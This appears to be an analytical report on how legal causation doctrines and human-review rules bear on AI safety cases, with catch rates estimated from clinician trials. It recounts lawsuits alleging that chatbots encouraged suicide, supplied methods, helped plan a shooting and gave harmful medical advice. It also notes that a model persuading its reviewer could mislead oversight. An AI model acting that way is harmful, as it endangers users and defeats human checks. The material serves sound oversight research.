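Under section 390 of the second Restatement, someone who supplies an object to a person they can see is likely to misuse it can also be liable for the result. This is called negligent entrustment, and most of the cases concern cars. In an opinion on Justia, North Dakota's highest court saw no reason to exclude other objects that are dangerous in incompetent or inexperienced hands. Whether a chatbot's answer is like an object is a harder question, and courts faced a version of it long before chatbots existed.

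### Flight charts and a mushroom guide

In November 1964 an airliner flew into high ground on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people aboard. The crew had been using a chart published by Jeppesen that showed the approach from above and from the side. The two drawings were the same size and seemed to share a scale, but the view from above covered 15 miles and the side view covered only three. In *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1981), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a finding that the chart was a defective product.

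Every figure on the chart was correct. The court reasoned that the chart was useful because it turned the figures into a picture a pilot could grasp at once, and the picture was misleading. The pilots were trained professionals with full authority to abandon the landing, but that did not free Jeppesen from liability.

In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the same court went further. An aircraft had hit a mountain in Alaska in 1973, killing six people, while its crew was following a Jeppesen chart. The chart showed a landing procedure designed by the US government. Jeppesen argued that it had reproduced the procedure accurately, but the court held it strictly liable, meaning the plaintiffs did not have to prove carelessness. An AI developer whose model repeats a dangerous error from an official source might not be able to use that source as a defense either.

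The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, became critically ill, and both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The court held that the ideas and expression in a book are not a product for purposes of strict liability, and that the publisher had no duty to investigate whether the contents were accurate.

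The judges distinguished the mushroom guide from Jeppesen's charts by writing that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, whereas the guide was like a book on how to use a compass. They also worried about free speech, because publishers might not publish much if they were liable for every mistaken idea.

The victim's choice did not decide any of these outcomes. The mushroom pickers relied on the book much as the pilots relied on the chart, and both were using the information in the ordinary way. The publisher won because of what it sold and the value the court placed on free expression. *Winter* is therefore not evidence that a bad mushroom guide is safe or that its readers catch the mistakes.

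Language models produce both kinds of text. A general explanation of how the kidneys clear a drug resembles the guide. "Give this patient 40 milligrams at 8 p.m." looks more like the chart, because it is specific to one situation and someone can follow it without further thought. The comparison is imperfect, since Jeppesen sold identical copies of a fixed chart while a model writes a new answer each time, but it suggests that a developer's legal position weakens as its product becomes more useful for making a particular decision. Prescription drugs also have a special rule, the learned intermediary rule, about warning the doctor instead of the patient.

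### The chatbot lawsuits

Lawsuits over chatbots, mostly brought after suicides, have started to raise the same issues. American courts have traditionally treated a suicide as a superseding act, with exceptions such as when the defendant had custody of the person. Plaintiffs therefore have to argue that an exception applies, or that the old rule does not suit a product that talks to people for hours when they are at their most vulnerable.

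In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the companion app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on a chatbot, which had urged him to "come home" shortly before he died. The company relied heavily on the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. The judge was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, a distinction similar to the one between *Jeppesen* and *Winter*. She was deciding whether Garcia could proceed if her allegations were true, and no jury ever decided whether they were. *The lawsuits that could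 give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a November 2025 court filing, the company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that the harm resulted at least in part from his misuse of the product, including breaches of its terms of use.

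The argument about misuse is almost exactly the claim that the user's choice broke the causal chain. Under section 449, the reply would be that vulnerable teenagers talking to a chatbot about suicide are one of the hazards that can make its design careless. The figure of 100 referrals is more useful to a safety case and concerns what the model did, but it doesn't measure how often referrals work. If the parents' allegations are accurate, a user can receive many referrals and still come to harm.

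In the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a gunman's crime comes between ChatGPT's output and the harm to the victims. The widow of a man who died alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A survivor, Reese Gourley, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

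Much could depend on how specifically the court describes what OpenAI had to foresee. If the court asks whether OpenAI could foresee that one particular student would commit a massacre, OpenAI's argument is strong, because that is hard to predict. But section 449 favours the widow if the court asks whether OpenAI could foresee that somebody among hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with one, which is much easier to predict.

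Florida filed its own suit on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, but that ruling was about which court should hear it. Stan also reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Neither these rulings nor the one in *Garcia* decided, after hearing evidence, whether a user's own act had broken the causal chain.

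Other suits are closer to the flight charts because the plaintiffs say someone followed specific advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A Florida pastor says ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). If the allegations are true, neither user wanted the harm or knew the advice was wrong, so the claim that their choices broke the causal chain would be much weaker than in *Kennedy*.

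More rulings will come. Stan counted over 20 suits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, and in October the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more. A safety case that relies on the claim that a person's choice breaks the causal chain could therefore become outdated because of a judgment in someone else's lawsuit, even if the model and its users stay the same.

### Borrowing the test without the conclusion

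Part of the legal reasoning applies to safety cases, although the tasks differ. A court decides who should pay or go to prison for one past event, while the writer of a safety case estimates how often something will happen across millions of uses.

Factual cause is worth borrowing from law because it determines which deaths the objective should cover. The rule in section 449 is also worth borrowing, to decide which human acts belong in the analysis. For each person who acts on the output, the writer can ask whether the likelihood of that person's mistake or crime is one of the reasons to worry about the system. If so, the act is part of the hazard, and the writer cannot treat it as someone else's responsibility.

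A pharmacist who approves a bad dose at the end of a long shift clearly qualifies, because hospitals know that people get tired. A nurse who murders a patient with a drug that the assistant was right to recommend does not. The recommendation may be a factual cause, since the drug might not have been on the ward without it, but the assistant makes such murders no more likely than any other method of prescribing would. The lawyer and the risk analyst both exclude the murder, for roughly the same reason.

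The legal test has an advantage over the usual practice of listing hazards by what the model might do, because it requires safety case writers to consider what people are likely to do with the output, including careless and criminal behaviour.

A safety case should not conclude that a system is safe because its developer would not be liable. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of using it to carry out an attack in a given year. The developer could truthfully say of any one attacker that nobody could have predicted the attack, and a court could dismiss every lawsuit, but the developer should still expect about 10 attacks a year. If users act independently, the chance of a year without any is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about one in 22,000.

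Courts also have reasons for denying liability that are unrelated to danger. The publisher in *Winter* benefited from the court's concern for free speech, and a settlement like Character.AI's leaves the question of cause unanswered. The burden of proof also differs, because a plaintiff must prove that a chatbot caused a death, while a developer making a safety case must show that its system is safe. Weak evidence could therefore leave a developer free of liability but without a valid argument for safety.

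People can also make this mistake in the other direction. A developer might lose a lawsuit over the only serious injury in a billion conversations. That verdict could be fair to the injured person, but a regulator could learn little from it about how often the system hurts people.

A defender of the chain-breaking claim can object that analyzing only risk ignores people's right to make their own choices. Knives and chemistry textbooks contribute to deaths, but few people think their makers should have to prevent every one.

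The objection is reasonable, but developers should address it in the safety case's objective. A developer can state that the objective excludes harms that informed adults knowingly choose for themselves, and a regulator can accept or reject that objective. The exclusion would cover the man in *Kennedy*, but not the people shot at Florida State University, who made no choice about ChatGPT, or a patient whose pharmacist was misled.

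A reviewer should look for statements like "the pharmacist is responsible for the final decision" in the hospital's safety case. Such a statement may be correct, and the hospital's lawyers may need it, but the reviewer should ask the hospital to move it out of the argument about patient harm and replace it with the measured share of the AI's errors that pharmacists catch.

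## Testing whether a review counts as independent under current rules

The court cases above mostly depend on what the second person did or knew. A few rules depend instead on whether that person was in a position to judge at all, which is closer to what the hospital has to establish about its pharmacist. The oldest of these rules is American and protects drug companies.

### The learned intermediary

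A company that sells a dangerous product in the United States normally has to warn the people who will use it. Prescription drugs are an exception. Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company that gives the prescribing doctor an adequate warning has generally met its duty to warn the patient. The name appears to come from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, a 1966 federal appeals decision, according to the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al* (1999). The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon (2007) reported that almost every American jurisdiction had adopted the rule.

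Judge John Minor Wisdom explained the reasoning in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974). Prescription drugs are complicated and affect people differently, so the doctor's choice is "an individualized medical judgment bottomed on a knowledge of both patient and palliative". Courts also did not want companies' warnings to undermine patients' trust in their doctors, thought companies had no good way to reach patients, and doubted that patients would understand the technical detail. These other reasons would hold even if doctors were poor judges of risk. Most of the exceptions follow from Wisdom's reason, the only one that concerns the quality of the decision.

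In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), the maker of a polio vaccine had a duty to warn recipients directly, because they got the vaccine at mass immunisation clinics where no doctor weighed the risks for each person. Courts also cite *Reyes* for this exception. In *Samuels v. American Cyanamid* (1985), which concerned vaccines for travellers, the company had to warn recipients if it knew that they ordinarily got the vaccine without an informed intermediary meaningfully weighing the risks and benefits. On that reasoning, a professional who is present but doesn't weigh them gives the company no protection. The same year, Massachusetts's highest court made an exception for oral contraceptives, partly because women usually chose the pill themselves and saw a doctor about it once a year, which left the doctor in a passive role.

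*Perez* concerned Norplant, a contraceptive that doctors implanted under the skin of the arm. The women who sued said Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* without mentioning side effects, or the pain and scarring that removal could cause. The New Jersey Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that a company that markets a drug directly to patients can owe them a proper warning as well. In such cases the doctor's involvement does not necessarily break the chain of causation, and a jury may have to divide responsibility between doctor and company.

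The court also doubted that doctors still played the role the rule gave them. It cited a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients, in which only a third said their doctors had told them about dangerous side effects of the drugs they were taking. The figure depends on patients' memories, and it measures whether doctors passed warnings on, not whether they prescribed well. Still, it is evidence about what intermediaries do, which most of the legal argument lacks.

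Few courts followed New Jersey. Shook, Hardy & Bacon knew of no other court that had adopted the advertising exception by 2007. A federal appeals court had applied the ordinary rule to Norplant itself under Texas law. *The Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2007), a law review article, defends the rule as the most effective way to get good warnings to patients. A safety case should therefore borrow the reasoning in *Perez* without presenting it as settled law.

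The general principle, from the American Law Institute's 1997 Restatement on product liability, is that the manufacturer should warn health professionals who are "in a position to reduce the risks of harm". If the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that they will not be in that position, it has to warn the patient.

Applied to AI output, these decisions suggest that a developer could rely on a human review only under certain conditions:

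- The developer has told the reviewer how the system tends to fail. "It may make mistakes" gives a pharmacist nothing to act on, whereas "it often overlooks kidney function" does.
- The reviewer judges each case individually and knows things about it that the system does not.
- The reviewer can change the outcome.
- The developer has no reason to know that the review is a formality.
- The developer does not go around the reviewer. If the hospital's app shows patients the recommended dose before the pharmacist approves it, some will press for it, and she may end up as passive as the doctors in the contraceptive case.

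AI developers will find it harder than drug companies to claim they didn't know a review was a formality. A drug company rarely sees how a doctor reaches a decision, but an AI developer may have a log showing that a pharmacist approved 200 doses in ten minutes, or one every three seconds.

The analogy has limits. A drug's main risks are the same from one box to the next, so a label can list them. A language model can make a new mistake in every answer, so a warning can only describe the usual types. The doctor's judgment was also an addition to other checks, since the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, had approved Norplant. But under American law, software that advises doctors can be exempt from FDA oversight partly because the professional is able to check the advice.

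### The FDA's independent-review criterion

The FDA regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA explains how it interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. The current version dates from 29 January and replaced one from earlier that month.

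Exempt software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines. It must support or provide recommendations to a health professional. Its purpose must include letting that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendations.

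The hospital's assistant would meet the first two criteria if it read only records and test results. Pharmacists and nurses count as health professionals. The third criterion is less certain, because the FDA excludes software that gives a specific treatment output or directive, and the assistant recommends one drug at one dose. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. To be more certain of meeting the third criterion, the hospital could have the assistant list several suitable options.

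To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how they built and validated it, and how it performed in clinical studies. The output should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. In one of the FDA's examples, software for kidney failure shows how the patient's details match a named practice guideline and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record.

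That would only partly address the hospital assistant's failure to mention the kidney condition in its summary. A flag for missing kidney results could alert the pharmacist if the record never mentioned the condition. But if the record did mention it and the assistant ignored it, no flag would appear because the input was complete, and she would have to read the record herself to learn of the condition.

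The FDA does not consider software for a critical, time-sensitive decision to meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendation. An assistant that recommends vasopressors for sepsis in intensive care would almost certainly fail this criterion. The agency does not plan to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA keeps it under active oversight. The agency explains that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings, so developers cannot be sure where the line falls.

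This rule is the most specific in this section about what a reviewer needs to see, but meeting it depends on what the developer intends and provides. A company could supply all the recommended information and meet the criterion even if most pharmacists never opened it, and visible sources can mislead those who do. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to find out whether they meet the criterion, but it does not set a share of errors that professionals must catch.

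Language models also make it unclear what "the basis" is. The pharmacist can look up a dosing guideline that the assistant cites, but if the assistant writes a paragraph of reasons, those may not be the reasons that produced the dose. A pharmacist who finds the paragraph convincing has checked an argument for the dose but learned little about how the assistant arrived at it.

A hospital should be especially careful about citing the exemption as evidence of safety. Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so its developer does not need the FDA's clearance or approval to sell it. Congress removed this outside check on the assumption that a professional will be able to check the software's recommendations. If the pharmacist approves whatever she sees, neither check protects the patient. Congress did not make the same assumption about patients or their carers, so software that gives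 them recommendations still counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some of it.

### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, makes it harder for a company to avoid Article 22 by having a person take the last step.

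SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness and sells the scores. A lender refused a loan to a woman, referred to as OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It also used the argument that a human decides, saying that it merely sent information to its partners, who made the actual decisions.

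The German court hearing her case had found that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, so the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The duty to explain would then fall on the bank alone, which generally could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

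As a result, a company may produce such a score only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, such as explicit consent or a national law with suitable safeguards. How far the ruling extends beyond credit is uncertain. A drug dose significantly affects a patient, so someone could make a similar argument about the hospital's assistant. But the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023), and another company could present evidence that its customers often depart from its scores.

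SCHUFA's test comes closer than the FDA's criterion to measuring the review, because its result depends on what people do with the output. But how often people follow a system doesn't show how many of its errors they catch. Suppose the hospital's assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. A pharmacist who rejects 20 recommendations follows the assistant 98% of the time, whichever 20 they are. The pharmacist catches every error if those are the 20 wrong ones, and none if all 20 were good.

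The follow rate can still expose a bad review. If the pharmacist rejects only five of the 1,000 recommendations, she cannot have caught more than five of the 20 errors, so her catch rate is at most 25%. In general, the catch rate cannot exceed the share of outputs rejected divided by the share that are wrong. A hospital can calculate this ceiling from its ordinary logs and a separate estimate of how often the assistant errs. A high ceiling does not show that the review is good, since the rejected outputs may all have been correct.

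### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU product law requires an outside body to assess. It can also qualify through one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, creditworthiness and education. The hospital's assistant would probably qualify as a product, if EU law treats it as a medical device that needs such an assessment.

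Draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 state that having a person involved "has no effect on the classification" of a listed system as high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), which quotes the passage, explains that a person's involvement cannot change what the system is for.

Article 6(3) does offer a way out for some listed systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out the four conditions, any one of which can be enough:

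- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Human involvement can help show that a system fits one of these descriptions. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants probably would not, even if a recruiter read every application. According to Cuatrecasas, another law firm, the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. The exemption does not apply if the system is part of a larger one whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The Act also rules out the exemption for any listed system that profiles people, so a credit-scoring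 system like SCHUFA's could not qualify.

Disclaimers will not help much either. Under the general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), terms of service that exclude high-risk uses are insufficient if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines had no formal timetable for adoption, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026).

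Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the article in full. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with sufficient authority. These duties are separate, so a developer must design for oversight even if it tells the hospital to supply a pharmacist, and buying a well-designed product does not relieve the hospital of its own duty.

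Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate in areas such as policing or border control. Separate checks may still not be independent, because two people looking at the same blurred photograph can easily make the same mistake.

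The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route. Some systems already on the market will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, though under the Commission's draft, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until the duties apply, a hospital can use Articles 14 and 26 as a design standard, but its safety case should not imply that a regulator has enforced them.

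Even when the duties apply, regulators will have to decide what counts as effective oversight. Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test it. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work and record whether they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. A checklist is cheap but may pass a review that doesn't work. An experiment produces real evidence, but it takes expertise and money, and its results may not hold in another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That seems to rely too much on the checklist for a safety case, because a pharmacist who never rejects anything could meet every item, and no experiment would follow.

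### A checklist for the reviewer's position

The American and European rules have different purposes, but they have four requirements largely in common:

| The reviewer needs | Where it comes from | What the hospital could show |
|---|---|---|
| Access to reasons | The FDA's independent-review criterion; the gap in SCHUFA, where the bank could not explain the score; Article 14 | The pharmacist sees the patient's full record, the sources for the dose and a list of the assistant's known weaknesses |
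| Competence | The learned intermediary rule; Articles 14 and 26 | She has training in these drugs and in the assistant's typical errors |
| Time | The FDA's exclusion of urgent decisions | The queue leaves her long enough to check each dose against the record |
| Authority to refuse | The Restatement; Articles 14 and 26 | She can reject a dose without anyone's permission, and past rejections have stood |

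Time for review has the weakest legal support because Article 14 does not mention it. A hospital might therefore satisfy an auditor while giving its pharmacist far more doses than there is time to check. A safety case should still include time, since access to the full record is of little use to a reviewer who has only three seconds to read it.

Failing one item can be enough to show that the review stops no errors. If the pharmacist has no power to refuse a dose, her catch rate is zero however many errors she notices. Passing all four items shows only that she has permission to review and the means to do it. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, observes that outsiders can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor proxy for whether that person can do the job. A pharmacist who approved all 20 wrong recommendations could have the same access, training, time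 and authority as one who stopped them all. The checklist therefore does not measure her catch rate, and until the hospital does, its safety case still has to assume a pass-through rate of one.

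## Measuring how often reviewers stop a wrong output

To replace that assumption with a measurement, the hospital might first look at published trials of doctors who work with AI. Most report how often doctors are right with the AI's help. But the hospital needs to know how often its pharmacist is right when the assistant is wrong, and average accuracy in a trial can be high even if the reviewers caught none of the AI's mistakes.

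### Why average accuracy does not give a catch rate

Average accuracy mixes the catch rate, c, measured here as the chance of a right final decision when the model is wrong, with r, the chance of a right final decision when the model is right. If a is the model's own accuracy, then:

average accuracy = a × r + (1 − a) × c

Suppose the assistant recommends 1,000 doses, of which 50 are wrong. If a pharmacist approves them all, 950 of the final doses are right. If another pharmacist corrects 30 of the wrong doses but mistakenly changes 30 right ones, 950 are still right. Both pharmacists have an average accuracy of 95%, but the first has a catch rate of zero and the second has a catch rate of 60%.

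Average accuracy also becomes less informative as the assistant improves. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, average accuracy is only five percentage points higher with a reviewer who catches every error than with one who catches none. If it is right 99% of the time, the difference is one point, which a small trial could easily miss.

Counting correct final decisions is a stricter test of reviewers than counting rejections, because a pharmacist can reject a wrong dose and replace it with another wrong dose. The stricter test suits a safety case better, because a patient whose pharmacist does this still gets a wrong dose.

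### A trial that recorded answers before and after the advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected the counts needed to calculate a catch rate. They recruited 46 physicians who treat skin disease, from 21 countries, and gave each 16 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 320. The physician first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and lists the passages behind its answer. The physician rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. The researchers did not plant CORA's errors, and the invitation did not warn physicians that some answers would be wrong.

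Across 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% before they saw CORA's answer to 82.6% afterwards. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Many studies would have reported only accuracy. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, over 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

When CORA was right, physicians who began with a wrong answer switched to CORA's 64.3% of the time. When CORA was wrong, physicians who began with the right answer kept it in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92%) if they thought no source passage supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they thought at least one did.

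The 64.6% leaves out physicians who were wrong from the start, so it isn't the catch rate for all of CORA's errors. Chanda and colleagues don't report that rate, but it can be calculated from their counts. Physicians began with a wrong answer 215 times. CORA was right in 171 of those cases and wrong in the other 44. Physicians ended up with the right answer in 110 of the 171 cases and in none of the 44.

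| Physician's first answer | Decisions where CORA was wrong | Ended right |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| All | 92 | 31 (34%) |

The catch rate was therefore about 34%, and the other 66% of CORA's wrong answers ended in a wrong decision. Before seeing CORA's answer, the same physicians had been right on 48 of these 92 decisions (52%), so they would have made fewer wrong decisions in these cases without it.

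### Shared mistakes and abandoned answers

A reviewer can miss an error because they don't know the right answer, or because they know it and give it up. The catch rate combines these:

c = u × k + (1 − u) × g

Here u is the share of the model's errors on which the reviewer would be right without help, k is the share of those right answers the reviewer keeps, and g is the share of initially wrong answers the reviewer corrects despite the bad advice. In this trial, c = 0.52 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0 = 0.34.

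The value of u is low because physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong. Physicians were right unaided on 73% of the decisions where CORA was right, but on only 52% of those where it was wrong. A safety case has to count this tendency as dependence between the reviewer and the model. If a hospital had tested its physicians on ordinary questions, found them 71% accurate, and assumed they would catch 71% of CORA's errors, its estimate would have been about twice the true rate.

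The value of g was zero because none of the reviewers who did not already know the answer corrected themselves, even though they had CORA's sources and time to reconsider. This is a reason for caution about relying on such reviewers. However, they were instructed not to consult textbooks or colleagues, and a pharmacist who can look up the dose in a table might well correct the mistake.

The catch rate was lower when physicians thought a passage in the sources supported CORA's wrong answer. They thought so in 46 decisions and ended with the right answer in 8 of them (17%). In the other 46, they found no support and ended with the right answer in 23 (50%). They had started with the right answer about equally often in the two groups (23 and 25 times), so the gap isn't simply due to knowing less about one set of questions.

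That doesn't prove the sources changed anyone's mind. Physicians rated the passages after they had seen CORA's answer and committed to their own, so those who were already wavering may have been readier to see support. Researchers could settle this by assigning good and misleading sources at random, as Chanda and colleagues recommend. Still, the result weakens any safety case that treats visible sources as proof of independent review, which the FDA's criterion might encourage. About half of CORA's errors came with a source that looked supportive to the physician, even though nobody had chosen those sources to deceive. A model that tried to persuade its reviewer could mislead them more often.

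### How far to trust the 34%

An average of 2.3 physicians answered each question, so the 92 decisions probably come from only about 40 questions. The decisions are not independent, because one especially misleading answer could have fooled several physicians. The usual 95% interval around 34% would run from about 25% to 44%, but it assumes independent decisions.

Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ were 0.5, which is a guess, the 92 decisions would carry as much information as 56 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 23% to 47%. Each physician also answered 16 questions, so the interval would be wider still if some physicians defer more than others. The split by sources is even less certain, and Chanda and colleagues give an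 interval of 17.2% to 52.6% for the 34.8%.

The test conditions probably matter more than the statistics, and several of them may have helped the physicians. They had to commit to an answer before seeing CORA's, whereas a pharmacist normally sees the recommended dose first. They had to judge every source before they could move on. The session took only 20 to 30 minutes, and one answer in eight was wrong, so they had recent reminders that CORA made mistakes.

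Other conditions may have worsened the physicians' performance. They had no patient to examine, no record beyond the text of the question, and nothing at stake. The researchers also used only the questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, fewer than half of the full set. On the rest, CORA might have made more mistakes, but its sources might also have looked weaker and made physicians more cautious.

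The trial is evidence that qualified people who are paying attention can have a catch rate as low as 34%, even when average accuracy rises by 11.8 points. The hospital should not copy the 34% into its safety case as the pharmacist's catch rate.

### Other trials with clinicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

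Physicians who were offered the unaltered recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18.3 percentage points. On the main measure, a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, the two groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages understate the drop in accuracy on the flawed cases, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If both groups did equally well on the three sound cases, and the unaltered group was equally accurate on both halves, the second group was right on about 62% of the flawed cases, or about 54% using the adjusted gap. That is well above 34%, but part of the reason may be that some physicians never saw the errors. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI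 Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

A trial of pathologists gives a catch rate directly, although the AI classified images, not text. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same 658 cases with and without the AI's prediction, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the prediction and 91.7% with it. The prediction was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologists still reached the right diagnosis in 26 of those, a catch rate of 21.7%.

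The unaided readings suggest that deference caused few of the other 94 errors. In 93 of them the pathologist's diagnosis matched the AI's wrong one, but in 81 of those 93 the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 had moved from right to wrong. At most 39 of the 120 unaided diagnoses can have been right, so u was no higher than 33%. Because the pathologists usually got these cases wrong on their own, telling them to trust the AI less would have prevented few of these errors.

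The 120 readings also come from far fewer cases. If all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, the AI was wrong in only 15 cases, and a different 15 could have given a very different rate. The pathologists' own impressions would not have revealed the problem, because their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the AI's help.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports that clinicians diagnosing autism with an AI aid were correct 40.0% of the time when its suggestion was wrong and 62.5% of the time when its suggestion was right.

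| Trial | Right when the AI was wrong | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues | 34% (31 of 92) | Exam-style questions, no reference books |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Roughly 54% to 62%, inferred | Some physicians never consulted the AI |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 21.7% (26 of 120) | Images, and probably only 15 cases |
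| *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* | 40.0% | One specialised diagnosis |

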